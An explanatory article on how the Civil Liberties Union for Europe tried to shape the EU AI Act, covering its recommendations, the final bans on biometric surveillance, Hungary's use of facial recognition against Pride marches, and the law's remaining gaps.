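# The Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the EU AI Act

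## What is Liberties, and what did it ask the EU to put in the AI Act?

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) is a non-governmental organisation that campaigns for civil liberties in the European Union. It is based in Berlin, has a presence in Brussels, and works through a network of national rights organisations. Since 2021 it has tried to shape the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April of that year. Much of what Liberties wanted concerned the state's use of AI, including police cameras that recognise faces and the software that courts, border guards and benefit offices use to make decisions about people.

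Liberties registered under German law in January 2017. According to its *About Us* page, the Open Society Initiative for Europe helped it get started, and its main foundation donors are the Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation and the Oak Foundation. The network had 19 national organisations in July 2021 and 21 in October 2025, when Liberties published *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025). Its 2026 membership page, *Our Network*, lists 24 names, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Members also campaign under their own names, so a member's signature on a joint letter does not commit Liberties.

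A few people did Liberties' work on AI. Eva Simon, a human rights lawyer, heads the Tech and Rights programme, according to Liberties' *Core Team*. Jascha Galaski wrote the organisation's 2021 paper on the Commission's proposal. Orsolya Reich, then senior advocacy officer, and Jonathan Day wrote and spoke for Liberties during the 2023 negotiations.

### How the AI Act works

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm lawmakers expect from them. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. Article 6 and Annex III define high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Some systems are high-risk because they form part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as certain machines or medical devices. Others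 are high-risk because of their purpose. Annex III lists the areas concerned, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. For nearly all other AI systems, the Act requires little beyond telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, which the 2021 draft called the "user", is whoever uses the system, such as a bank, a police force or a town council. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. The law firm Dechert (2021) traced this procedure to EU product-safety law, under which either the manufacturer or a qualified outsider, called a notified body, does the assessment, depending on the product and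 its dangers.

An EU law of this kind begins with a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each agree on an amended version. Negotiators from all three institutions then work out a single text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. When the trilogue on the AI Act opened in mid-2023, the civil-liberties group Statewatch complained that the secrecy created an extra barrier for organisations that wanted a say. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages.

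### The recommendations of July 2021

Liberties answered the Commission's consultation on 12 July 2021 with *Recommendations on the Commission's AI Regulation Proposal*. It welcomed the idea of banning some practices outright and the plan for a public database of high-risk systems. It found the rest "far from adequate" and made six recommendations.

| Subject | What the Commission proposed | What Liberties recommended |
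|---|---|---|
| Biometric surveillance and social scoring | A ban on police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions; no ban on social scoring by companies | Bans without exceptions, for public authorities and companies alike, including identification from recordings |
| Checks on high-risk systems | Self-assessment by the provider for most Annex III systems | Assessment of every high-risk system by an independent body |
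| Predictive policing | Permission, under high-risk rules | A ban |
| Emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes | Light transparency duties | A ban on emotion recognition in important decisions, with exceptions such as medicine; a ban on sorting people by gender, ethnic origin, or sexual or political orientation; high-risk rules for deepfakes |
| Public database | Entries for high-risk systems | Entries for every AI system that a public authority uses |
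| Enforcement and remedies | An advisory EU board, new national authorities, no clear route for complaints | A more independent board, enforcement by data protection authorities, a complaint mechanism and collective redress |

Liberties argued that surveillance keeps people away from demonstrations and that any exception to a ban would invite abuse. It objected to predictive policing, in which software estimates the likelihood of future crimes, because the software learns from data shaped by institutional racism. It cited a Dutch pilot project in which cameras and sensors tracked cars, and each car's risk score depended partly on whether the people inside were of Eastern European origin. It judged emotion recognition unreliable because facial expressions vary between cultures. Although it cited a study that found 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic, it wanted stricter duties for deepfakes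 instead of a ban, because the same technique can give a synthetic voice to people with Lou Gehrig's disease.

Liberties called for independent assessment because the Commission's proposal required an outside assessor for only one type of Annex III system, remote biometric identification. Companies selling software for border control or predictive policing, for example, would check their own products. Liberties thought such companies lacked the necessary expertise, and that wanting to reach the market before their competitors gave them a reason to play down risks and treat the assessment as a formality. It added that researchers and journalists had already found bias in software for credit scoring, recruitment, court decisions and education.

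The Commission's general answer, in its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, was that it would keep to the minimum rules necessary and avoid a disproportionate rise in the cost of putting AI on the market. *Recital 125* of the final law, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, adds that professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, and that the risks here are of a different nature. A body that has long tested machinery may have no experience in judging whether a hiring tool disadvantages women. The recital therefore says that providers of stand-alone systems should as a general rule do the assessment themselves, "at least in an initial phase".

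This is a serious practical difficulty that Liberties did not resolve. It asked for "an independent oversight body" without specifying which one or where its staff would come from, and in the same paper it described the data protection authorities as understaffed and underfunded. But the recital does not address the conflict of interest. Many software companies are also new to judging discrimination, and they have a product to sell. Certifiers' inexperience is a good reason to introduce outside assessment gradually, but not to leave it out permanently.

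Liberties wanted public authorities to be open about the AI systems they used, whatever the level of risk. People cannot opt out of the police the way they can leave a bank whose software seems unfair. Liberties objected that the proposed database would show which high-risk systems were on the market but not who was using them, and it wanted each entry to name the user and the purpose. It also complained that authorities regularly ignored procurement procedures and spent public money on technology that was not always the most efficient choice. Journalists and watchdogs could look into this if they knew what the authorities had bought.

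A register that broad is hard to reconcile with the Commission's principle of leaving low-risk systems almost free of duties. Liberties proposed no threshold, so the register would cover a town hall's translation tool as well as its fraud-detection software. There is still a good argument for it, because if only high-risk systems were registered, outsiders would have no way to notice a tool that its maker had wrongly classified as lower-risk.

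Liberties asked for remedies because the proposal imposed duties on companies but gave people harmed by an AI system no clear course of action. Someone who lost a job or an asylum claim because of a faulty score could not tell from the text whether to turn to the police, a court or an ombudsman. Liberties wanted a complaint mechanism modelled on Articles 77 and 78 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Those articles let people complain to a data protection authority and take that authority to court. Liberties also wanted the Act to let people seek redress as a group and let workers challenge an employer's invasive AI system without fear of retaliation.

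Authorities need enough staff to handle complaints. The Commission expected each member state to need between one and 25 full-time posts for oversight, and Liberties called it inconceivable that a single person could do the job. It preferred to give the work to the existing data protection authorities, which already applied the GDPR to AI systems, provided that governments gave them more money. It welcomed fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue but doubted that understaffed authorities could investigate well enough to impose them.

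### Parliament's draft and the risk-based approach

The July 2021 paper does not call for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which later became central to Liberties' campaign. In a FRIA, a deployer works out whom a high-risk system could harm, and how, before using it. Other groups made the case for it that November in *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), arguing that much of the danger lies in how an organisation uses a system, which the provider cannot fully foresee. This also weakens the case for relying on outside assessors, who would likewise examine the product before anyone had used it.

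European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and eight other organisations drafted that statement, and 120 signed it. Liberties did not sign, although several of its present members did, including the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Poland. The list of signatories in EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first in* (2021) also does not include Liberties.

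Parliament adopted its version of the Act on 14 June 2023, with FRIAs in it. Reich and Day, in *EU AI Act*, called the draft a victory for human rights. They praised its bans on real-time biometric identification in public places, on most identification from recordings, and on several kinds of predictive policing. They also welcomed the requirement that public authorities register their systems and publish their FRIAs. The draft included much of the 2021 list. Reich and Day did not list independent assessment of high-risk systems among the draft's gains or its omissions. A FRIA is also a self-assessment, but by the deployer, so publication mattered greatly to Liberties because it lets outsiders test the result.

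They specifically criticised Parliament for declining to ban AI profiling by sensitive characteristics in migration and asylum cases, limiting the right to an explanation to decisions involving high-risk systems, and not supporting a right for people to have public interest organisations represent them in official complaints about AI systems.

Reich and Day's most fundamental complaint was about the risk-based approach. Under every draft, they wrote, a system that lawmakers had neither banned nor classed as high-risk stayed "basically unregulated". If lawmakers misjudged a risk, the people affected would have little protection. Ideally, they argued, anyone deploying any AI system would have to consider its risks and whether to reduce them. In the 2021 memorandum, the Commission defended the approach as proportionate, saying the law should impose burdens only where a system is likely to pose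 a high risk to safety or fundamental rights.

The objection is strong against a fixed list, because the same software can be harmless in one office and do serious harm in another. It is harder to defend as a rule for everyone. Taken literally, it would require a shop that adds a chatbot to its website to carry out an assessment, and Reich and Day did not explain how light that assessment could be. Liberties itself had accepted in 2021 that disclosing that a simple chatbot is a machine was arguably enough. Most of its 2021 recommendations had worked within the Commission's tiers, by asking for particular systems to move to a higher tier. By March 2026, when the EU was preparing to amend the Act, Liberties was defending the Act's "risk-based framework" in *Response to the Call for Evidence for the Digital Fitness Check* (2026).

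### The open letter of September 2023

During the trilogue, Liberties led a coalition of its own. With the European Civic Forum and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, it drafted and coordinated an open letter, *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law* (2023). Sixty-eight organisations signed, including Amnesty International, Access Now, EDRi and 14 that are now in Liberties' network. The news service Agence Europe covered the letter on 28 September.

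The signatories asked the negotiators to require FRIAs for all high-risk systems, with findings open to public scrutiny, and to reject the Council's amendment that would exclude AI for national security from the Act. They also asked for the Commission's original Article 6(2) to be restored, because Parliament and the Council had both added ways for a provider to decide that its own system in an Annex III area was not high-risk. Liberties had criticised that original text two years earlier for being too weak.

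The letter differed from other appeals in its concern with the rule of law. The signatories argued that a government could use gaps in the Act to further weaken democratic institutions in member states where they were already fragile. In *To protect our rights, the EU AI Act must include rule of*, an opinion piece for Euronews, Simon and Day went beyond the letter's formal demands by calling for the impact assessments to cover the rule of law as well as individual rights. They gave the example of criminal courts that use AI to reduce judges' workload, where judicial independence and the right to a fair trial are at stake.

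Liberties signed several other appeals that year without drafting them. One was Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence*, from the start of the trilogue. Thirteen organisations wrote it, including Liberties' Irish member. They asked for a register of all AI systems in the public sphere, much as Liberties had in 2021, though this does not prove that the idea came from Liberties. Late in 2023 Liberties joined a smaller group in signing Avaaz's *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*, which called for compulsory FRIAs in private companies as well as public bodies and opposed leaving general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to voluntary codes. In December it was one of 70 signatories of a letter published by EDRi (2023) that urged the negotiators to resist the Council's proposals on police use of AI.

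## Did the AI Act ban the surveillance that Liberties wanted banned?

The AI Act bans some of the surveillance that Liberties wanted banned. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The final law bans more emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing than the Commission had proposed, but it bans less of almost every practice than Parliament's draft would have, and less than Liberties demanded in 2021.

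The answer depends largely on when the police look for a match. In real-time identification, software compares faces with a database while people are still in front of the camera, or very soon afterwards. In post identification, the police search recordings later. Liberties wanted both banned, because police barred from scanning a crowd live could film it and search the footage the next day.

The last column below gives the Act as adopted in 2024, before the AI Omnibus added further prohibitions in 2026.

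| Practice | Liberties, 2021 | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in public places | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, with exceptions | Ban | Ban for police, with exceptions for certain searches, threats and serious crimes |
| Post identification | Ban for everyone | High-risk | Ban, except for police investigating severe offences with a court's approval | No ban; high-risk |
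| Biometric categorisation | Ban on sorting people by gender, ethnic origin, or sexual or political orientation | Duty to tell people | Ban where the system uses sensitive characteristics | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exemption for law enforcement |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in important decisions, with exceptions such as medicine | Mainly a duty to tell people | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
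| Predictive policing | Ban | High-risk | Ban where based on profiling, location or past offences | Ban on predicting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality traits |

Most of what the negotiators removed from Parliament's draft concerned the police and border guards. *Packed with Loopholes* (Day, Iwańska and colleagues, 2024), the assessment that Liberties published with two partner organisations, objected that authorities could still use emotion recognition on asylum seekers. The ban on biometric categorisation in *Article 5* does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Day and colleagues read this as a blanket exception for the police.

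The AI Act bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban also exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. It is unclear whether the ban would cover the Dutch pilot project that Liberties criticised in 2021, because that system scored cars and did not rely solely on who was inside.

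The ban on real-time identification does not cover shops and town councils, although Liberties had warned in 2021 that a shopping mall could run the same cameras as the police. In July 2025, Liberties (2025) mistakenly told the Commission, in a consultation on high-risk systems, that Article 5 prohibits remote biometric identification for purposes other than law enforcement. Article 5(1)(h) covers only use "for the purposes of law enforcement". The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* adds that the ban does not affect Article 9 of the GDPR, which governs biometric data used for other purposes.

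Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A mall that uses cameras to identify shoppers may therefore be acting illegally, but a shopper would have to complain under data protection law. In 2024, Day and colleagues correctly listed remote identification outside law enforcement among the high-risk uses.

### When the police may identify people in real time

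Article 5(1)(h) lets the police use real-time identification in public places for a limited set of purposes, and only where strictly necessary:

- They may search for missing persons and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation.
- They may try to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack.
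- They may locate or identify a suspect in a crime listed in Annex II, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* describes Annex II as a list of serious crimes. The list includes murder, rape, drug trafficking, sabotage and environmental crime, but not joining a banned demonstration.

Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law that allows such use and sets detailed rules for it. The police force must then complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system. For each use, it needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority may agree only if it finds the use necessary, proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people it targets. The police may not base a decision that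 harms someone solely on the system's match.

In an urgent case the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. The Commission's original proposal set no deadline for the request, and Liberties criticised the proposal for letting the police bypass the judge.

Day and colleagues argued that the exceptions still "undermine the whole purpose of the ban". They expected governments to use them to identify and harass protesters, and to pass national laws legitimising uses of facial recognition that data protection authorities had stopped. They also wrote that the police could skip the impact assessment in urgent cases, but the Act lets the police postpone only the registration and the authorisation. They were right that the public would not see the assessment.

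Even a search for one missing person requires the system to scan everyone who walks past. The cameras and software may also stay in place after the search ends, where they could be used for another purpose. Liberties therefore argued in July 2025 that even a terrorist threat could justify only temporary, clearly marked equipment. The Act limits the time and area of each use but does not require the police to remove the cameras.

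Lawmakers justified the exceptions in Recital 33 as narrowly defined situations in which the public interest outweighs the risks. Finding an abducted child is the easiest example to defend, because searching station footage the next day may be too late. The four-year threshold excludes minor offences, and a judge decides whether each use is justified. Liberties had answered part of this argument in 2021, when it wrote that there was no evidence that less intrusive police methods would fail to achieve the same aims, but it did not say which methods would find an abducted child in time.

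The exceptions are narrower than Liberties' criticism suggests. The loosest is probably the one for a "foreseeable" terrorist attack, since a government could claim that an attack was foreseeable at almost any large public event. Much would then depend on how closely the judge examined the evidence. The Act's separate exclusion of national security gives governments a broader way to avoid the ban.

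### What Liberties asked of the Commission's guidelines

The Commission had to publish guidelines on interpreting the bans, and it consulted outside groups in late 2024. Liberties published its submission as *Maximizing Fundamental Rights Protections in the AI Act* (2025). Liberties deliberately left out real-time identification and concentrated on five bans that it thought had received less public attention.

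Liberties wanted the exemption for "objective and verifiable" facts in the ban on predictive policing to apply only when a judge or another independent authority had checked those facts. It also regretted that the ban covers predictions about individuals but not about places or groups, and asked for the ban to be interpreted as broadly as possible.

Article 5 also bans building facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Liberties wanted the Commission to judge whether scraping is targeted separately for each person. Most people in footage from a single street at a particular hour have nothing to do with the investigation, even though the footage may seem targeted.

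Liberties asked for "race" to include ethnicity, and for sexual orientation to include gender identity. On social scoring, it asked the Commission to cover stand-ins for personal data, such as postcodes, whose use in a Dutch fraud-detection system had disadvantaged poorer people and migrants. It also wanted clearer thresholds for the ban on manipulative AI, which depends on terms such as "significant harm".

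The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines did not give Liberties what it wanted on scraping, because they treat collecting faces from a pre-defined group as targeted, and the Act bans only untargeted scraping. They also leave crime predictions about places outside the ban, though the Commission had little choice there, since Article 5(1)(d) refers to the risk that "a natural person" will commit an offence.

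The passage on real-time identification, the subject Liberties had left out, later helped it most. Under paragraph 310 of the guidelines, a police search stops being real-time after a significant delay, and a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

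### Facial recognition and the Hungarian Pride ban

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament changed three laws within 24 hours and without public consultation. The changes, which took effect on 15 April, required the police to ban any assembly that breached Hungary's 2021 restrictions on showing or promoting homosexuality to minors, which in practice meant Pride marches. Taking part in a banned assembly became a petty offence punishable by a fine of up to €500. The police also gained the power to use facial recognition for every petty offence, including jaywalking.

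Previously the police could use facial recognition in criminal investigations and, from 2024, for petty offences that carried a prison sentence. Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee describe these rules in their *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025) to the United Nations. They add that anyone who covers their face at a demonstration risks up to a year in prison, so protesters cannot legally hide from the cameras.

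Liberties and three partners argued that the new rules broke the AI Act. Their argument, set out in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2025), starts with how the police obtain a name.

An officer takes a still image from footage of a protest and sends it to the state's facial recognition system. The software converts the face into a biometric template, a numerical description of its features. It compares the template with others made from identity cards, passports and driving licences, and returns the five closest matches. The police then decide which of the five may be the suspect.

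Simon and colleagues argued that identifying a protester from a still photograph can be real-time identification, because the delay matters, whatever the format of the image. Such a search otherwise looks like post identification, which Article 5 does not ban. Article 3(42) defines a real-time system as one that captures, compares and identifies "without significant delay", and expressly includes short delays. Recital 17 refers to "near-live" material. Under paragraph 310 of the guidelines, a search would still be real-time if the protester had probably not yet left. A march lasts for hours, so a match that takes ten minutes would easily count as real-time.

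The paper then had to show that the police would be using the system for law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences. It argued that Hungarian law already treats petty-offence proceedings as criminal for data protection purposes. The Court of Justice also looks at an offence's nature and penalty as well as its official label. If only the label counted, a government could escape the ban by renaming a crime. None of the exceptions in Article 5 covers people at a peaceful march, and Hungarian law does not require a judge's prior approval.

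The argument is convincing if the police identify people during the march. Simon and colleagues believed that officers could connect directly to the system from a demonstration, but they based this on their reading of Hungarian law and said they had asked the police to confirm it. Between March and July 2025, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the authorities about the software's accuracy, capacity and processing speed. The authorities refused to provide this information, although the processing speed helps determine whether the ban applies.

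If the police waited until the following day, the same search would probably count as post identification. The Act's rules on post identification were not yet in force, and they are much weaker. Article 26(10) generally requires authorisation within 48 hours, but not for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to an offence. A photograph of someone at a banned march might qualify, particularly if petty offences count as criminal, as Simon and colleagues argued. Expecting a fine by mail gives a protester much the same reason to stay at home as expecting to be stopped by police on the street. The lack of a ban on post identification may therefore matter more to protesters than the exceptions for real-time use.

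Hungary would still have to comply with other laws. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* that using facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester had violated the right to private life. Simon and colleagues also argued that the Hungarian rules breached the rights to privacy, expression and assembly in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

According to Liberties, the Hungarian government claimed that the system complied with the AI Act because it was "near-instant". Presumably the government meant that a short delay took the system outside the definition of real-time, but Article 3(42) includes short delays in that definition. A better defence would have been that the police would search the images only after the gathering had ended.

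### The letters to the Commission and the position in late 2026

The Commission first responded publicly a few days after the vote, when a spokesperson told Zsiros, for the Euronews article *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*, that the plan's legality would depend on whether the police used the software in real time or afterwards. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, called the plan illegal. The spokesperson stated the law correctly, but only the Hungarian authorities could settle when the police would use the software.

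In June 2025, days before Budapest Pride, Liberties and its partners sent an open letter to the Commission's president. More than 40 organisations signed it, according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). According to Liberties' *Facial Recognition to Target Pride in Hungary*, the letter asked the Commission to open an infringement procedure, through which it can take a member state to the Court of Justice. It also asked for interim measures in a pending Court case about Hungary's 2021 law.

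Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June because the city organised it as a municipal event. Hundreds of thousands of people marched. The authorities announced they would not fine the marchers but began a criminal investigation of the mayor, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Hungary*.

The march in the southern city of Pécs had no such protection. The police banned it, and Hungary's supreme court upheld the ban. On 29 September, Liberties wrote to the Commission again with ECNL, EDRi and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union. Their letter, *Civil Society Calls on Commission to Act* (2025), described the Pécs march as the first event to fall fully under the new laws. It repeated the call for an infringement procedure and asked the Commission to seek a court order suspending the laws during the case.

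The march took place on 4 October despite the ban. The police questioned its organiser as a criminal suspect and recommended that prosecutors charge him. ECNL reported that observers had seen facial recognition vans at both the Budapest and Pécs marches, but the vans' presence does not show whether officers identified anyone on the spot. A year after the amendments, ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition in Hungary "remains unchallenged".

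Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán's government in April 2026. Equaldex's *Censorship of LGBT issues in Hungary*, an entry in a user-edited database, records that the Court of Justice ruled against the 2021 law and that the police stopped using facial recognition against Pride events that month. The claim about facial recognition needs better evidence. In June, the police accepted the next Budapest Pride, but the legal provisions that could be used against marchers were still in force, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026).

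On 13 October 2026, Hungary's parliament voted by 139 to 51 to amend the 2021 law (Bayer, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, taz, 2026). Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reports that the new text no longer links child protection to sexual orientation or gender identity. This may leave the ban on Pride marches with little to enforce, because the assembly law relied on the 2021 restrictions.

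The power to use facial recognition for petty offences does not depend on those restrictions, and neither Bayer nor Meduza reported its repeal. ECNL intends to help Hungarian groups seek its repeal, and to support possible court cases if the law stays.

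## What other gaps did Liberties find in the final law?

On 4 April 2024, three weeks after Parliament approved the final text, Liberties, ECNL and the European Civic Forum published *Packed with Loopholes*. In it, Day and colleagues concluded that the Act "fails to effectively protect the rule of law and civic space", where civic space means people's freedom to organise, protest and criticise those in power. They accepted that the Act holds developers to high technical standards, for example on documentation and data quality, but found its safeguards for people's rights much weaker. They blamed lawmakers for putting industry, the police and the security services first.

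Besides the exceptions to the bans, Liberties listed four flaws: providers can exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules, the Act does not cover national security, fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) require too little, and civil society has no guaranteed role in applying the law.

### The high-risk exemption

Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system with a purpose listed in Annex III is not high-risk, if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

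- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the Annex III areas.

A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances, reliability or behaviour.

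Suppose a welfare office buys two tools. One sorts incoming papers into payslips, leases and medical certificates. Annex III covers systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits, but the provider could probably exempt this one, because Recital 53 lists sorting incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task. The other tool uses each applicant's income, household and past claims to score their likelihood of fraud. That is profiling, so the provider cannot exempt it, even if a caseworker makes every final decision.

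Day and colleagues worried about systems between these two, which a provider might describe as preparatory although they influence decisions. A third tool, for example, might summarise each applicant's file for the caseworker. It would not score anyone, but an applicant may lose a benefit if the summary omits a medical certificate. The exemption in Article 6(3) applies where "any" of the four conditions is met, so a provider could argue that a preparatory task qualifies without separate proof that it has no material influence.

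Once a provider exempts its system, the welfare office is also freed from its duties to carry out a FRIA, assign trained staff to oversee the system and tell applicants about it. Applicants lose their right under Article 86 to an explanation of the system's part in a decision. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives applications for public benefits as an example of where it can be hard to tell whether an AI system has treated someone unfairly.

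Day and colleagues wrote that the exemption gives this power to "companies and public authorities alike". A public authority has the power only when it is the system's provider, for example because it developed the system itself, so a welfare office that buys its software cannot reclassify it.

There is a good case for some exemption, because without one the document sorter would need the same risk management and conformity assessment as the fraud score, with little benefit to applicants. Providers that claim the exemption must document their reasons before selling the system, show them to the authorities on request, and register the system in the EU database, though the Commission later proposed to abolish the registration duty in the AI Omnibus. An authority that doubts the classification can re-examine the system and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified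 a system to avoid the rules.

These checks depend on somebody noticing the mistake. Day and colleagues doubted that the new authorities would have the money and staff to investigate every exempted system. Journalists could help by searching the database for welfare software, but entries for policing and migration go into a non-public section. Under the 2024 text, those entries do not have to include the provider's grounds for the exemption. The profiling rule covers many of the most dangerous systems, so a strict interpretation of "preparatory task" would address much of the objection, though it would do little about secrecy in policing.

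In its July 2025 submission on high-risk systems, Liberties also found gaps in Annex III. It wanted the list to include close-range biometric identification, where a system compares one person's data with many entries in a database. Unlocking a phone would not count, because the phone checks only whether the user is its owner. Liberties argued that police and migration authorities were likely to use close-range identification widely, and that the practice encouraged stops based on skin colour.

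In the same submission, Liberties asked for any replacement or upgrade of the language model inside a high-risk system to count as a "substantial modification", which triggers a new conformity assessment. A new model can change how a system treats people even if nothing else changes. But developers update models often, sometimes only to fix small faults. A full reassessment each time could discourage providers from installing improvements, including ones that reduce bias.

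### The exclusion of national security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity". The exclusion therefore covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. Day and colleagues warned that a government could invoke national security to introduce systems the Act otherwise bans, such as mass biometric surveillance, without any of its safeguards. They wrote that France and Hungary had already used national security to justify wider police surveillance and restrictions on assembly and expression. When Liberties presented the open letter of September 2023, it gave the example of Pegasus, spyware that some member states had secretly used against journalists and opposition politicians.

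Governments relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union to justify the national security exclusion. It says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Recital 24 of the Act repeats this argument and adds that security work has its own operational needs and national rules. Day and colleagues argued that the treaties do not justify such a broad exclusion and that the exclusion contradicts the case law of the Court of Justice. They accepted that national security could justify exceptions, but wanted each one assessed separately under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

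They named no judgments. Two from October 2020, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, come closest to their argument. The Court rejected several governments' claim that EU privacy law did not apply to national rules that made telecoms companies keep customers' data or pass it to security agencies. It held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security, and then examined whether the rules were proportionate.

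The judgments support only part of Liberties' case. The Court was interpreting a directive that already governed telecoms companies, and it added that the directive does not apply when a state intercepts communications itself without imposing duties on those companies. So the EU could probably have regulated companies that sell AI to intelligence services, and Article 4(2) did not force lawmakers to exempt them. But the judgments did not require lawmakers to regulate these companies. The Charter cannot easily fill the gap either, because it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law.

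The exclusion is also less complete than the report's phrase "rights-free zone" suggests. It covers national security systems only if they are used "exclusively" for that purpose. According to Recital 24, a system sold for both intelligence work and policing must comply with the Act, as must an intelligence system that the police later use. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court linked national security to activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. A government would struggle to show that a peaceful march fits that description. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply.

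But someone would first have to discover the surveillance. Day and colleagues said it was unclear how the public, or the people under surveillance, could check or challenge a government's claim that a system served national security. Secrecy is a reason to keep details from the public, but it does not explain why intelligence services should have no duties under the Act. Lawmakers had already created a non-public register for the police and could have required something similar for intelligence services.

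Day and colleagues also blamed the Act for tipping the balance towards a broad national security exemption in the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. That exemption assumes that security activities will still respect international human rights law, a condition missing from the Act's own exemption in Article 2(3).

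### What a fundamental rights impact assessment requires

Article 27 requires a FRIA from public bodies and from private organisations that provide public services, such as schools or hospitals, before they use a high-risk system from Annex III. Any company that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, must also do one. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A private employer that screens job applications with AI usually doesn't have to do one, although hiring software is high-risk.

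The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the people likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer, then describe its human oversight and what it will do if those harms occur. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not need that authority's approval.

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no FRIAs, so their inclusion was a gain for civil society. Day and colleagues wrote that they had "successfully convinced EU institutions" of the need for FRIAs. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) makes the same claim in the same words, which suggests the organisations saw this as a joint success.

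Day and colleagues named three weaknesses. Deployers have to list possible harms but have no clear duty to decide whether those harms are acceptable or to prevent them. They do not have to consult the people affected or civil society. Police and migration authorities do not have to publish even a summary of the results.

The first two criticisms are accurate, and the negotiators removed stricter rules that were in Parliament's draft. That draft would have barred deployers from using a system if they could not find a way to mitigate its risks. Most deployers would also have had to involve representatives of the people affected, as far as possible, and allow six weeks for replies. Recital 96 of the final Act says only that deployers "could" involve such groups. The third criticism does not go far enough, because the duty to publish a summary comes from the registration rules, which apply to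 public authorities. A private bank must do a FRIA for its credit scoring, but the Act does not require it to publish any findings. Day and colleagues also did not list the absence of private employers from the FRIA requirement as a weakness.

A defender of Article 27 could answer that a FRIA does not need its own power to stop a system. Discrimination law and the GDPR already forbid many of the harms in question, and the provider must reduce risks before selling a high-risk system. A written assessment might also help a claimant show that the deployer knew of a danger, but only if the claimant can obtain it.

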